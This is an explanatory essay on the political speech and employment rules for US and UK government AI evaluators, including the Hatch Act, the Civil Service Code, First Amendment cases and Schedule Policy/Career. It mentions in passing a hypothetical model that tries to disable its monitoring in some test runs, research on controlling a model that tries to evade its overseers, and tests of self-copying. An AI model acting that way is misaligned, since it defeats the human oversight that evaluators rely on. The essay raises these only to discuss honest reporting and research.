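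OSC does not seem to have published an opinion on any AI group. No title on its list mentions AI, although it also answers individual questions by letter, phone and email. The judgments below are therefore inferences from the regulation and the environmental letter.

A 501(c)(3) charity that researches catastrophic AI risk is almost certainly nonpartisan, even if it publishes alarming reports and calls for strict regulation. The Hatch Act would let an evaluator belong to it, speak at its conferences and ask a friend to donate, though other ethics rules limit her fundraising, particularly from companies that deal with her agency. Effective altruism as a whole cannot be a partisan political group, because it is a movement and not a committee, club or other organisation.

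A 501(c)(4) lobby that presses Congress for an AI testing bill is probably nonpartisan too. It would become partisan if it endorsed candidates or paid for adverts urging voters to defeat a senator who opposed the bill. The case is harder if the lobby also has a separate political committee, but OSC lists its opinion on serving as an officer of an organisation with such a committee under nonpartisan activity, which suggests that a committee does not automatically make its parent partisan. An evaluator would need to check again in each election year, because a lobby can begin endorsing candidates at any time.

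The clearest cases are the super PACs of two rival networks, Public First and Leading the Future, which are very probably partisan political groups under the Hatch Act. Both networks spend money on congressional races, Public First for candidates who favour AI safeguards and Leading the Future for candidates who want lighter regulation. Backing candidates of both parties is unlikely to change their status, though supporters might reasonably call them nonpartisan for that reason. Congressional seats are partisan offices, so working to elect a Republican to one and a Democrat to another is political activity in both races. It is harder to say how OSC would classify an arm of either network that ran only issue adverts.

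### Five things the evaluator might do

Suppose the evaluator is an ordinary NIST employee with strong views and a good deal of spare time.

The Hatch Act allows a federal employee to tell a colleague over lunch in the office that the White House's halt on publishing the centre's assessments was reckless. But 2018 guidance from the Office of Special Counsel suggests that timing and audience matter. Its example was Trump's decision to move the American embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. Someone who criticised the move days after the decision was less likely to be engaging in political activity than someone who raised it years later, just before an election, with a colleague known to have strong feelings about it. If the employee brings up the halt every day in the October before an election with a colleague in a swing district, it may begin to look like campaigning.

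That evening she considers signing "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories were company employees, so suppose the organisers had opened it to everyone.

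The letter makes a policy request to the government, so signing it is issue advocacy. The Hatch Act would not stop an evaluator from signing at her desk, though rules on working time and official titles might. A further restricted employee could sign as well, since the regulation lets her sign even a political petition as an individual. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but their endorsement does not make it partisan. The answer would change if a super PAC ran the letter as part of a campaign, or if the text told readers whom to vote for. Rubio's complaint about the Gaza letter raised the same issue of coordination. The Hatch Act does not settle whether an evaluator should publicly side with staff at the companies whose models she tests.

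Next she writes an essay at home arguing that AI companies should face mandatory testing. The essay is lawful, and she could also urge readers to vote for a particular candidate, but she risks violating the Act if she combines the endorsement with her job. In 2024 a Justice Department employee wrote in an opinion piece that she would not vote for Biden or any Democrat unless the party's leaders called for a permanent ceasefire in Gaza and an end to the Israeli occupation. A note with the article initially mentioned where she worked. The article came out on a Friday, and the following Monday senior department lawyers and ethics officials accused her of violating the Hatch Act, according to The Intercept (2024).

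That was an accusation, not a ruling, and naming an author's employer is arguably different from using an official title to sway an election. Still, the evaluator could easily avoid the dispute by leaving NIST out of her author's note if she wants to write "I won't vote for anyone who opposes testing". If she wants to mention NIST, she should leave out how she votes and ask her ethics office about the other rules on titles.

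She then gives $200 to one of Public First's super PACs from her phone, which is legal at home but illegal in her office. The super PAC's thank-you page has a donation link to share, and she sends it to three friends from her old job at an AI company. Sending the link is very likely a violation even at home and off duty, because she is asking other people for political contributions. She could safely have sent them the group's policy paper with no request for money.

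Finally, she spends her Sundays knocking on doors for a House candidate who promises to fund AI testing. As a NIST employee, she may do this and even manage the campaign, as long as she never uses her title, asks for donations or campaigns while on duty. If she worked at the NSA, she could not canvass with the campaign, but she could still tell people which candidate she preferred and put a sign in her yard.

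### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

OSC investigates complaints under the act and, for most employees, can bring a case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disciplinary cases against civil servants. If the board finds that an employee broke the act, it may reprimand, suspend, demote or dismiss her, bar her from federal jobs for up to five years, or fine her. The regulation caps the fine at $1,000, which an evaluator could easily afford, but a five-year ban could end her career in government testing. In the financial year 2025, OSC received 694 new complaints and resolved 711, according to Government Executive (2025).

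Senior officials face a different process. In *Special Counsel Dellinger Announces Updates to OSC's Hatch Act Enforcement* (2024), the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) announced that it would bring cases against White House staff to the board instead of referring them to the president. It also banned campaign items featuring current political figures from federal workplaces year-round. OSC rescinded both policies in April 2025, under the new Trump administration. It doubted that the board had power over the most senior White House staff and thought the year-round ban placed too heavy a burden on free speech.

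The Office of Special Counsel explained in *OSC Announces Updates to Hatch Act Enforcement Rescinds past Advisory Opinions* (2025) that employees could not display a presidential candidate's mug in the office before an election but could display it afterwards. An evaluator may therefore display the mug of a defeated candidate who campaigned on AI safety, but must remove it if the candidate runs for another office.

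Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, criticised the reversal in *Under temporary leadership, OSC reverses progress on Hatch Act*. It argued that well-connected officials such as Kellyanne Conway, a White House adviser in Trump's first term, had escaped punishment for flagrant violations while junior civil servants were often disciplined for less. CREW's criticism of the process was reasonable, because the president has little reason to punish an aide for helping his own party.

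OSC had also stopped bringing new cases against people who had left government while it waited for a ruling on whether the board could hear those cases. A judge at the board decided that it could, and OSC lifted the pause in December 2025. So an evaluator who breaks the act and then leaves for an AI company may still face a case.

The gap between senior and junior officials became more visible before the 2026 midterm elections. In August, OSC filed disciplinary complaints against two federal employees. Newhouse (2026), in *‘Glaring violations’ of the Hatch Act by senior Trump officials*, reported this alongside a watchdog's allegation that violations by senior officials had gone unpunished for months. According to IBTimes UK's *Nine of Trump's 15 Cabinet Secretaries Accused of Breaking Federal Law*, complaints had named at least nine of the 15 cabinet secretaries by October, although nobody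 had established that any of them broke the law. CREW published further complaints on 27 October in *The Trump administration’s midterms Hatch Act violation rampage* (2026).

One of the nine was Lutnick, whose department houses the US testing centre. On 13 October he appeared with Trump at a rally in Alaska for the Republican senator Dan Sullivan, and Trump introduced him by his official title. Two campaign groups complained that Lutnick's participation was an improper use of government authority. The administration replied that its officials attended such events in a private capacity, with approval from lawyers and ethics specialists, according to UA.News' *At least nine Trump cabinet members named in complaints*.

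Lutnick has a real defence, since cabinet secretaries may campaign, and some Senate-confirmed officials may do so even on duty. But he may not use his official authority to affect the election. Trump was the one who mentioned Lutnick's title, so the complaint may depend on whether Lutnick accepted or encouraged that. If OSC found a violation, it would report to the president, so Trump would decide whether to punish Lutnick over a rally where Trump had introduced him. If a NIST evaluator used her title at the same rally, her case would go to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

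There are also doubts about OSC's independence. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the Democratic congressman Robert Garcia asked OSC to investigate agency messages that blamed Democrats for the closure. His letter went to Jamieson Greer, who was both OSC's acting head and Trump's trade representative, according to MS NOW's *Trump’s partisan shutdown emails break the law, top Oversight Democrat says*. An official who holds both posts may judge every complaint fairly, but career officials would have reason to wonder whether he does.

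OSC's advice can also be hard to challenge. FEDweek's *Court Sides with OSC on Hatch Act Advisory Related to Impeachment* reported that a court declined to review the 2018 guidance on impeachment and "the Resistance" when opponents sued. The court reasoned that employees could appeal to the board if OSC charged them, and that lawsuits over advice would distract OSC from its advisory role. An evaluator who disagrees with an opinion may therefore have to risk a charge to contest it. If she is only unsure, she can ask OSC before she signs, posts or donates.

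## What may UK civil servants and government scientists say about AI risk?

British rules restrict what officials say about contested policy even if they never mention a party, whereas the US Hatch Act does not restrict most arguments about policy. A British evaluator who wants to criticise her government's AI policy in public therefore cannot rely on her criticism being non-partisan.

### The four values of the Civil Service Code

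The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires a code built on four values, which the UK government's current text, *The Civil Service code* (2015), defines. Integrity means putting public service above personal interests, and honesty means being truthful and open. Objectivity means basing advice and decisions on rigorous analysis of the evidence. Impartiality means judging each case on its merits and "serving equally well governments of different political persuasions".

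The Civil Service Code's duty of objectivity applies to officials whether or not they are worried about AI risk. They must present facts and options accurately to ministers and must not ignore inconvenient facts. If a model tries to disable its monitoring in three runs out of a hundred, an evaluator breaches the Code by leaving out those three runs to please a minister, or by reporting them without mentioning the other 97.

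The rules on political impartiality require officials to serve the government "no matter what your own political beliefs are". Officials must also keep the confidence of current ministers in a way that would let them build the same relationship with a future government. An evaluator who became famous for attacking a Labour government's AI policy might please the Conservatives, but a later Conservative minister would have reason to worry about being attacked too.

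The Code forms part of each official's contract, according to the Civil Service Commission's *The Civil Service Code*, so a breach is normally a disciplinary matter for the official's own department. The commission hears complaints about the Code, but no British body regularly publishes rulings on individual slogans and letters, as OSC does in the United States. British officials mostly have to ask their managers what is allowed, and departments may give different answers.

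Only Parliament can change the core duties in the act. The government can add to the rest of the Code by laying a new version before Parliament, without a vote. The Institute for Government notes that the government did so in 2015, when it began to require ministerial authorisation for contact with the media.

### Three groups of officials

The Civil Service Management Code, which sets rules for the terms departments give their staff, covers politics in more detail. The UK government's 2016 edition is still in force. The official web page, *Civil Service management code* (2013), was last updated in January 2026, but the only change logged since the 2016 edition is a new summary.

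The Management Code sorts officials by grade into a politically free group, a politically restricted group and everyone else. The Welsh Government (2022) calls the last group "intermediate" in its staff policy.

| Group | Who belongs to it | National political activity |
|---|---|---|
| Politically free | Industrial and non-office grades | Allowed, off duty and away from official premises |
| Intermediate | Officials in neither of the other groups | Allowed only with permission, given to the individual or to a whole grade or area |
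| Politically restricted | The senior civil service, the levels immediately below it, and trainees on the Fast Stream graduate scheme | Not allowed |

Restricted officials may still ask to take part in local politics. Departments should normally refuse permission to intermediate officials only if their posts are "sensitive". The Management Code counts a post as sensitive if it involves close policy support for ministers, lies in an area subject to national security, or requires the holder to speak regularly to companies on the department's behalf. An evaluator's post at UK AISI may well be sensitive, because much of the work could meet one of these tests.

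Permission for political activity can come with conditions. The Welsh Government gives the example of an official who may canvass anonymously by telephone but may not knock on doors or speak at meetings. An evaluator at the US testing centre may do any of these off duty without permission.

### Why the rules reach arguments about policy

The Management Code counts canvassing, holding party office and standing for Parliament as national political activities. It also counts "speaking in public on matters of national political controversy" and expressing views on such matters in letters to the press, books, articles or leaflets. Speaking and writing of this kind need not involve a party or candidate. An article arguing that AI companies should face compulsory safety tests could therefore count as political activity in Britain, whereas in the United States it would be issue advocacy.

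Even an intermediate official with permission to campaign must comment with moderation, particularly on matters for which her own ministers are responsible, and must avoid comment altogether on "matters of controversy" affecting those responsibilities. An evaluator at UK AISI, whose ministers are responsible for AI, therefore has less freedom to comment on it than an official in another department, who might be able to publish a mild article about AI regulation.

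The rules restrict arguing for a policy in public more than supporting a party in private. The list does not mention joining a party or giving it money, so the British evaluator can probably donate to a party that promises an AI safety law. But she could be disciplined for writing to *The Times* in favour of the same law.

What officials may say depends largely on what counts as controversy, which the Management Code does not define. A Conservative government founded UK AISI and a Labour one kept it, so the claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe does not divide the main parties in any simple way. Officials whose job is to measure that danger can hardly avoid mentioning it. Whether Parliament should force companies to delay a model is much more clearly a question for ministers. Statements such as "companies are not ready for what they are building" fall between the two, because one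 manager might read them as a technical finding and another as a demand for regulation.

A further catch-all rule bars officials from any political or public activity that compromises, or "might be seen to" compromise, their impartial service to this government or a future one. An official can break this rule through the impression she gives, even if her work is faultless.

### Joining a cause: the Northumbria ruling

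The High Court examined that kind of impression in July 2025, in a case about police officers. Northumbria's chief constable had let uniformed officers march in Newcastle's 2024 Pride parade and had joined them. Linsay Smith, a lesbian who opposes the idea that gender identity should override biological sex, argued that the force had taken a side in that dispute. The court ruled that the chief constable had acted unlawfully, because people who shared Smith's views could reasonably doubt that officers would treat them fairly if the police later had to deal with a clash between the two sides.

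The breach was publicly joining a cause when the force might have to deal even-handedly with that cause's opponents. It was a breach even though Pride is not a political party and nobody had to show that an officer had treated anyone unfairly.

The reasoning applies only partly to AI. Police officers have their own statutory duties of impartiality and the power to arrest people, and the case depended on the fact that officers marched in uniform with their chief's approval. An evaluator who goes to a "Pause AI" rally on a Saturday in ordinary clothes is in a very different position. A UK AISI stall at the rally would be much closer to the police case, because the institute tests the models of companies that the protesters want to stop. A company that received a bad report the next month could plausibly claim that the evaluators had already taken a side.

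The ruling is also open to a serious objection. If a subject becomes controversial whenever enough people object to it, the objectors can decide what officials are allowed to support. In late 2026 Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood cited the ruling when she backed a ban on uniformed officers at Pride, according to UA.News' *UK home secretary backs ban on police attending Pride in uniform*, which relayed a Guardian report. Nick Adams, who leads for the police on LGBTQ+ issues, criticised the description of those issues as controversial. An AI company that disliked talk of loss of control could try to limit what officials say about it by disputing it loudly. A sensible manager would ask whether the dispute concerns evidence, which officials may have a duty to report, or what the government should do about it.

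Wiltshire Police faced a similar claim over a stall at a Pride event in Swindon, so the courts may say more about when support becomes partiality.

The UK government has applied some of the same caution to causes in the workplace. It tightened the rules for staff networks, which bring together officials with a shared background or interest, by requiring a senior civil servant to approve every event and moving events outside working hours, according to the government's *Civil Service staff networks to only meet outside working hours*.

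### Publishing, speaking and posting

Career officials need clearance in advance for any publication, broadcast or public discussion that draws on official information or experience. They also need the relevant minister's authorisation for contact with the media, unless the department has agreed a dispensation, which can cover whole groups of posts. An institute can therefore arrange for its scientists to talk to journalists without a minister authorising each conversation.

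Officials may not take part in their official capacity, even anonymously, in research about attitudes to "political matters or matters of policy". Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers included a question about the probability of outcomes as bad as extinction, which is arguably a scientific question, and another about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which is a policy question. A government evaluator who wanted to answer should at least do so in a personal capacity.

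The rules on events became much stricter in June 2025, at least for a time, when new internal guidance barred mid-ranking and senior officials from speaking at events with question sessions or where organisers expected journalists (Markson, 2025, *New rules on officials speaking in public will have 'chilling effect'*). The Institute for Government warned that the ban would make policy worse, because officials would hear less from outsiders and the public would understand less about what government was doing. Amanda Spielman, former head of the schools inspectorate Ofsted, called the restriction "astonishing and unworkable" (Markson, 2025, *‘Unworkable’: Former senior civil servants question new public speaking rules*).

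The government said it was applying an existing rule. Georgia Gould, then a Cabinet Office minister, cited the Management Code's advance-clearance requirement in a written answer that July, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025). But clearing a speech is different from refusing to let an official take questions after it.

By October the government had considerably relaxed its restrictions on officials speaking in public. Nick Thomas-Symonds, the minister for the Cabinet Office, wrote that officials could take part in events with their sector, though departments might need to give further approval if journalists were likely to attend. He thought it important for officials to speak about their own responsibilities but wanted ministers to be "the primary voice for the government" (Markson, 2025, *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public*).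 The cabinet secretary had already confirmed that scientific and medical experts, and officials who work independently of ministers, could continue their public and media engagements.

That exemption seems to cover AI evaluators, but its limits are hard to know because the government has not published the guidance. A minister told the House of Lords in February 2026 that there were no plans to do so, according to Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2026). In March Thomas-Symonds said the updated version was still in development (Parallel Parliament), and no finished version seems to have appeared by November. Cabinet Secretary Antonia Romeo also plans to update the Civil Service Code in spring 2027, alongside a review of how the civil service is organised, according to UA.News' *Antonia Romeo announces changes to UK civil service performance assessment*. Until then, the 2015 Code, the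 2016 Management Code and the unpublished guidance apply.

Both documents were written with little thought for social media. The Management Code lists speeches, letters to the press, books, articles and leaflets as ways to express a view, but a public post is hard to distinguish from a short leaflet. The Scottish Government is more explicit in its rules for Scottish public bodies, warning that people may take likes and shares as opinions and that a note reading "all views are my own" does not protect the official. These rules do not bind UK AISI's staff, but they are sound advice for anyone subject to the same Code.

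The government asks officials to take more care before elections. The UK government's *May 2025 elections guidance on conduct for civil servants* requires them to ensure that nobody uses public resources for party purposes, and to avoid activities that could call their political impartiality into question. The *May 2026 elections guidance on conduct for civil servants* adds a warning about announcements, visits and social media posts on devolved or local issues. A report on a model's hacking abilities would rarely affect a council election. Before a general election, with national AI policy at stake, a party could use the same report against its opponents, and UK AISI might reasonably delay it by a few weeks unless the danger was urgent.

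### Outside advisers and the sacking of David Nutt

Scientists who advise the government without working for it have much more freedom, largely because of what happened to David Nutt. Nutt, a professor of psychopharmacology, was the unpaid chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. In 2008 the council advised ministers to keep cannabis in Class C, the least serious legal category for illegal drugs. Ministers moved it to Class B anyway. In a 2009 lecture, which a research centre published that October, Nutt argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy, and accused a former home secretary of distorting the science.

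Home Secretary Alan Johnson dismissed Nutt within days, arguing that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. He had a point, since ministers may find it hard to trust an adviser who publicly disputes every rejected recommendation. But Nutt was speaking as an academic about drug harms, which were both his own field and what the government had asked him to assess. If advisers can lose their posts for explaining their evidence, the public will wonder what the others are leaving out. At least five members of the council resigned in protest.

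The government responded in March 2010 with the Principles of Scientific Advice to Government. Ministers must respect the academic freedom of independent advisers, who may publish their research and discuss their advice in public even when it conflicts with policy. Advisers must respect confidentiality, make clear in what capacity they are speaking, and accept that elected ministers may weigh factors other than science. Under the code of practice for scientific advisory committees, which builds on these principles, committees are expected to work openly and report real disagreement among their members.

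An outside professor who advises ministers on AI could therefore tell a newspaper that the chance of catastrophe is 10% and that the government has ignored her committee. Yoshua Bengio had similar freedom in practice. He chaired an international scientific report on AI safety that the British government had commissioned, and kept warning about the technology as a university professor.

The Principles do not cover civil servants, including those who are scientists. Had Nutt been a Home Office official, the Management Code would have counted heavily against his lecture. Officials who have tested an unreleased AI model may have better evidence than any professor, but they have less freedom to discuss what it means. This restriction is partly justified, because companies would be unlikely to share unreleased models if evaluators could talk freely about them. But that is a reason to keep findings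 confidential, and it does little to explain why an evaluator may not publicly favour a law.

### Where UK AISI's researchers stand

UK AISI is part of a government department, not an independent advisory committee, so its staff do not automatically have the freedom that the Principles give to outside advisers. Researchers it employs directly are civil servants, even on contracts of a year or two, and so are officials on loan from other departments. How far the Code applies to secondees from universities or companies depends on their secondment agreements. Jade Leung's status as vice-chair is less clear and depends on the terms of her appointment.

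Senior researchers at the institute are probably politically restricted, because even without the technical allowance, its top salary would be in the range of the grades just below the senior civil service. Junior staff are more likely to be in the intermediate group.

The institute still publishes work on the dangers of AI. It releases assessments of models, such as the joint one on Kimi K3, and software that other evaluators can use. Its researchers co-author papers with academics and nonprofits, including work with Redwood Research on how to control a model that is trying to evade its overseers. They can publish alarming results with the institute's approval, but the difficulty starts when they add their own view of what ministers should do.

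UK AISI does not seem to have published separate speech rules for its staff. Its researchers have a good claim to the 2025 exemption for scientific experts, but it may not cover everything they say.

### A blog post, an open letter and a conference answer

If the evaluator who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% works for UK AISI on a two-year contract, at a grade just below the senior civil service, she is politically restricted.

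The British evaluator first drafts a blog post on how to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. She needs clearance because the post draws on her work, and she would probably get it. In a second draft she explains her 10% figure. Clearance is harder here because readers may mistake her own judgment for the institute's. But she recommends no policy, so a manager could reasonably approve the post if it is clearly labelled as her own view. In a third draft she argues that ministers should make testing compulsory, and she should expect a refusal. The American evaluator could reduce her risk by leaving her employer out of her author's note. That would not help the British evaluator, because her post would still draw on her official experience and concern her own ministers' responsibilities, and using a pseudonym would only make the breach harder to discover.

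Next, a friend at an AI company sends her an open letter urging the prime minister to slow the development of the most powerful models, much as "Pacing the Frontier" appealed to Washington. Signing it would be a public statement on a controversial matter that her own ministers are responsible for, so she should not sign, even in her own time and without her job title. If the letter went to the White House instead, she would have a better argument for signing, but British ministers also deal with Washington on AI, and her signature might still appear to compromise her service to them. A statement that only called for more research on loss of control would be easier to approve, since her institute already does that research. She would still have to ask permission, because the other signatories might be running a campaign.

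Joining a trade union would not get round this. Elected union representatives may comment on government policy to defend their members' legitimate interests, as long as they make clear that they are speaking for the union. As a representative, she could criticise a pay cut at the institute, but she could hardly call for a pause in AI development.

Finally, she presents a paper at a conference and someone asks how likely a catastrophe is and whether the government is doing enough. Under the June 2025 guidance, she might not have been allowed to take questions. Now she probably can, though she may need extra approval if journalists are present. She can describe the institute's published results and their uncertainty. She should have agreed beforehand whether she may give her own estimate of the likelihood, and should leave the question about the government to ministers.

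She must not mislead the audience either, because the Code forbids officials to deceive ministers, Parliament "or others". She may decline to give her estimate, but she may not call the danger negligible to spare her minister embarrassment. She could answer, "We found these behaviours in a small share of tests. I can't give you an official probability, and how to respond is a decision for ministers."

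## What legal protection does an official have for holding or voicing a strong view?

An official can follow the rules on speech and still lose her job over her opinions. Her chances of challenging the dismissal depend on her country, the kind of post she holds and whether she voiced the opinion as part of her work.

### The same warning in a memo and in an essay

In the US, the First Amendment limits how the government may punish its employees for speech. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the Supreme Court held that judges must weigh an employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on matters of public concern against the government's interest, as an employer, in running its services efficiently. Marvin Pickering, an Illinois teacher, had been dismissed for writing to a newspaper to criticise how his school board raised money and how much it spent on athletics. The Court ruled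 in his favour. His letter contained some errors, but nobody had shown that he lied or was reckless, or that the letter disrupted the schools.

*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) removed a large category of speech from that test. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo recommending that his office drop a case because he thought a search warrant rested on false statements. He claimed his superiors retaliated by transferring him and denying him a promotion. By five votes to four, the Court held that public employees who speak as part of their official duties do not speak as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect them from being disciplined by their employer for that speech.

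Suppose the American evaluator writes "I put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, and our tests can't rule it out" in a memo to her director, and again in a magazine essay she writes on her own time. If the agency moves her to duller work because of the memo, she has no First Amendment claim, though whistleblower law might help her if she had disclosed a serious danger. If it moves her because of the essay, it has to justify the move under *Pickering*.

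It seems backwards that she gets less protection for warning her superiors than for warning the public, and Justice John Paul Stevens made the same complaint in his *Garcetti* dissent. The majority answered that managers must be able to control the work they pay for. That is a good reason to let a director reject a weak memo, but a much poorer reason to let him punish an accurate one.

The essay would still count as a citizen's speech even though it is about her field. In *Lane v. Franks* (2014), the Court held that speech does not lose protection just because it concerns what an employee learned at work. The question is whether making such statements is ordinarily part of her job. An evaluator who also writes the centre's public blog posts would therefore have a harder case than one who only runs tests.

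She could still lose the balancing test. Courts give managers more latitude over senior staff and often accept reasonable predictions of disruption. If she called a company reckless while she was testing its model, the agency could plausibly argue that developers would stop sharing models with it. The agency would have a much weaker case against an essay that explained her 10% estimate and named no company.

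The government has a heavier burden when it restricts employees' speech in advance than when it punishes one employee for something already said. In 1989 Congress barred federal employees from taking payment for speeches and articles, even on subjects unrelated to their work. The employees who sued included a mail handler who lectured on the Quaker religion and a microbiologist who reviewed dance performances. In *United States v. NTEU* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the ban for rank-and-file staff like them. It reasoned that a general ban deters many people from speaking before any of them has caused trouble, so the government must show that their speech would actually harm its operations.

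A Commerce Department order forbidding all evaluators to write about AI risk off duty would therefore be harder to defend than discipline over one damaging essay. A similar question could arise over the administration's plan, mentioned in *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026), to have all federal workers sign agreements not to share "confidential" information. The government can protect unpublished test results, but a definition of "confidential" that covered an evaluator's general opinions would be open to challenge under *NTEU*.

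Federal employees usually cannot take these claims straight to an ordinary court. In *Bush v. Lucas* (1983), a NASA engineer said his superiors had demoted him for criticising the agency in public. The Supreme Court refused to let him sue his superior for damages because Congress had already created civil service remedies. Most employees who challenge a dismissal, even on constitutional grounds, must go first to the Merit Systems Protection Board and only then to a federal appeals court. An employee who loses access to the board may therefore find it harder to enforce her constitutional rights as well.

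### What the merit system adds

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 requires federal agencies to treat employees and applicants fairly whatever their political affiliation, and to protect employees from arbitrary action, favouritism and coercion for partisan purposes. The act enforces these merit principles through a list of prohibited personnel practices, three of which matter most to an official with strong views.

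Managers may not discriminate based on political affiliation. They also may not coerce anyone into political activity or punish a refusal, so the evaluator's director cannot make her donate to a senator who opposes AI regulation. Nor may managers discriminate based on conduct that does not harm the employee's or others' performance.

The ban on punishing harmless conduct is probably the most useful of the three for the safety community, because it does not depend on what counts as politics. If the evaluator spends a weekend at an effective altruism conference or gives a tenth of her salary to a safety charity, her manager cannot legally deny her a promotion for it. He could argue that the conduct affected her work, perhaps because a developer no longer trusted her, but he would need some evidence.

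### Does worry about AI count as a political affiliation?

A strong view on AI risk probably doesn't count as a political affiliation under the statute. In *Mastriano v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1983), a federal appeals court interpreted a similar phrase in the rules on new recruits, "partisan political reasons", to mean affiliation with a party or candidate. On that reading, neither the belief that AI could kill everyone nor a past job at Anthropic is a political affiliation.

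The First Amendment may protect more. In 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, began asking applicants for career jobs to write about how they would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. Three unions sued, and on 11 September 2026 Judge George O'Toole blocked the question. Raymond's *US judge blocks Trump administration's 'loyalty' question for job applicants* reports that O'Toole found the government probably had no legitimate interest in applicants' political beliefs. He wrote that the question "calls for the applicant's personal views on a political topic", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications*.

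O'Toole treated an opinion about an executive order as political even though the question did not mention a party. That helps an applicant who thinks the president's AI policy is dangerous. An agency may still ask whether she would carry out that policy, but not whether she agrees with it. His ruling is preliminary, and he declined to stop agencies from using answers applicants had already given. According to AFGE, one of the three unions that sued, OPM then told agencies to ignore those answers and introduced a new question.

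A former employer could matter if officials treat it as a sign of party loyalty. In *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), a police department demoted an officer because it wrongly believed that he was supporting a candidate for mayor. He had only collected a yard sign for his mother. The Supreme Court held that he could sue because the department's motive mattered, even though its belief was wrong. If officials dropped an AI researcher because they assumed that everyone from his company was a Democrat, he could make the same argument, unless politics was a legitimate requirement for his post. His case would be much harder to win if they only disliked the company, as some accounts of the Burns removal suggest.

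Dismissed diversity staff make a related argument in *Fell v. Trump*, which was still pending in 2026. They claim that the administration retaliated against them as perceived political enemies (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). If they win, officials hired to work on "AI safety" could argue that a later government had treated that label as political. The comparison is imperfect because Trump issued executive orders against diversity programmes but kept the US testing centre and renamed it.

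### Who has less protection

The bans on political discrimination cover nearly all career staff, but the means of enforcing them vary a great deal.

| Employee | Appeal to the board against dismissal | Who outside the courts investigates political discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Established career employee | Yes | OSC |
| Probationary employee | Traditionally only on narrow grounds, such as partisan politics | OSC |
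| Term employee | Usually after a year or two, but not when the term simply ends | OSC |
| Employee in Schedule Policy/Career | No | The employing agency |

Under an executive order of April 2025, probationary staff lose their jobs at the end of their probation unless the agency certifies that keeping them serves the public interest. An evaluator who published an essay on AI risk in her tenth month on the job would therefore take a much greater risk than a colleague with five years' service, even though the First Amendment applies to both.

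The mass dismissals of early 2025, which threatened most of the AI institute's staff, showed that employees can win in court without winning an order for reinstatement. In September 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that OPM had unlawfully directed agencies to fire thousands of recent recruits. He did not order the agencies to take them back, partly because the Supreme Court had signalled that it would overrule such orders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). He did make agencies correct personnel files that attributed the dismissals to the employees' performance. The government appealed, and AFGE listed no ruling from the appeals court by early October 2026.

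Term employees are vulnerable in a different way, because the agency can let the term run out without giving a reason. An employee who challenged this would have to show that her opinions were the cause.

OPM has also claimed new powers under its suitability rule to declare current employees unfit for federal service, order their removal and hear their appeals in place of the board. AFGE and three other unions sued in August 2026 to overturn the rule.

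### Schedule Policy/Career in late 2026

Schedule Policy/Career covers career posts that influence policy, and agencies can dismiss the people who hold them without the usual procedures. Trump created it as Schedule F in October 2020, Biden revoked it, and Trump revived it under the new name on his first day back in office. OPM's final rule took effect on 9 March 2026 and requires agencies to write their own policies against prohibited personnel practices (OPM, 2026). On 3 June Trump signed the order that moved people into the schedule.

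That order, the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), promises to fill the posts by merit "and not political affiliation". It justifies the change with a survey in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct. That is a problem, but the order also removes the outside check on political dismissals. OPM says that the bans on political discrimination and whistleblower retaliation remain, but that the employing agencies will enforce them instead of the Office of Special Counsel. An official who believed her department had dismissed her for her views on AI would have to complain to that department.

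Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, found that the order affects about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, fewer than the 50,000 OPM first estimated. OPM's director said that 97% of the positions were at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. The Commerce Department, which houses the US testing centre, was among the five departments with the most transfers. Some of the posts are scientific, such as those of epidemiologists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, estimated that up to 816 posts involve science and technology, according to Scientific American.

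Neither Bednar nor McKenzie mentions a post at the testing centre. An ordinary evaluator is probably too junior for the current list, but the head of a testing team is more likely to be on it. Bednar expects later lists to include more junior posts because he thinks the administration chose senior posts first to win in court.

Under Trump's January 2025 order, employees in the category do not have to support the president or his policies, but the agency can dismiss them if they fail to implement those policies faithfully. On paper, this is close to the ordinary duty of political impartiality. The danger is that a director could read a cautious test report as resistance to the president's AI policy, and his own department may be the only body that reviews the dismissal.

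No court seems to have ruled on whether the scheme is lawful, so it remains in force. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a group that supports environmental officials, sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case that July until the rule was final. In March 2026 the group combined its challenge with that of two unions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026). As of the 19 October docket reproduced in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*, the judge had not decided whether to accept the new complaint. In a second case, before Judge Paul Friedman in Washington, the plaintiffs updated their claims on 24 June in Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026).

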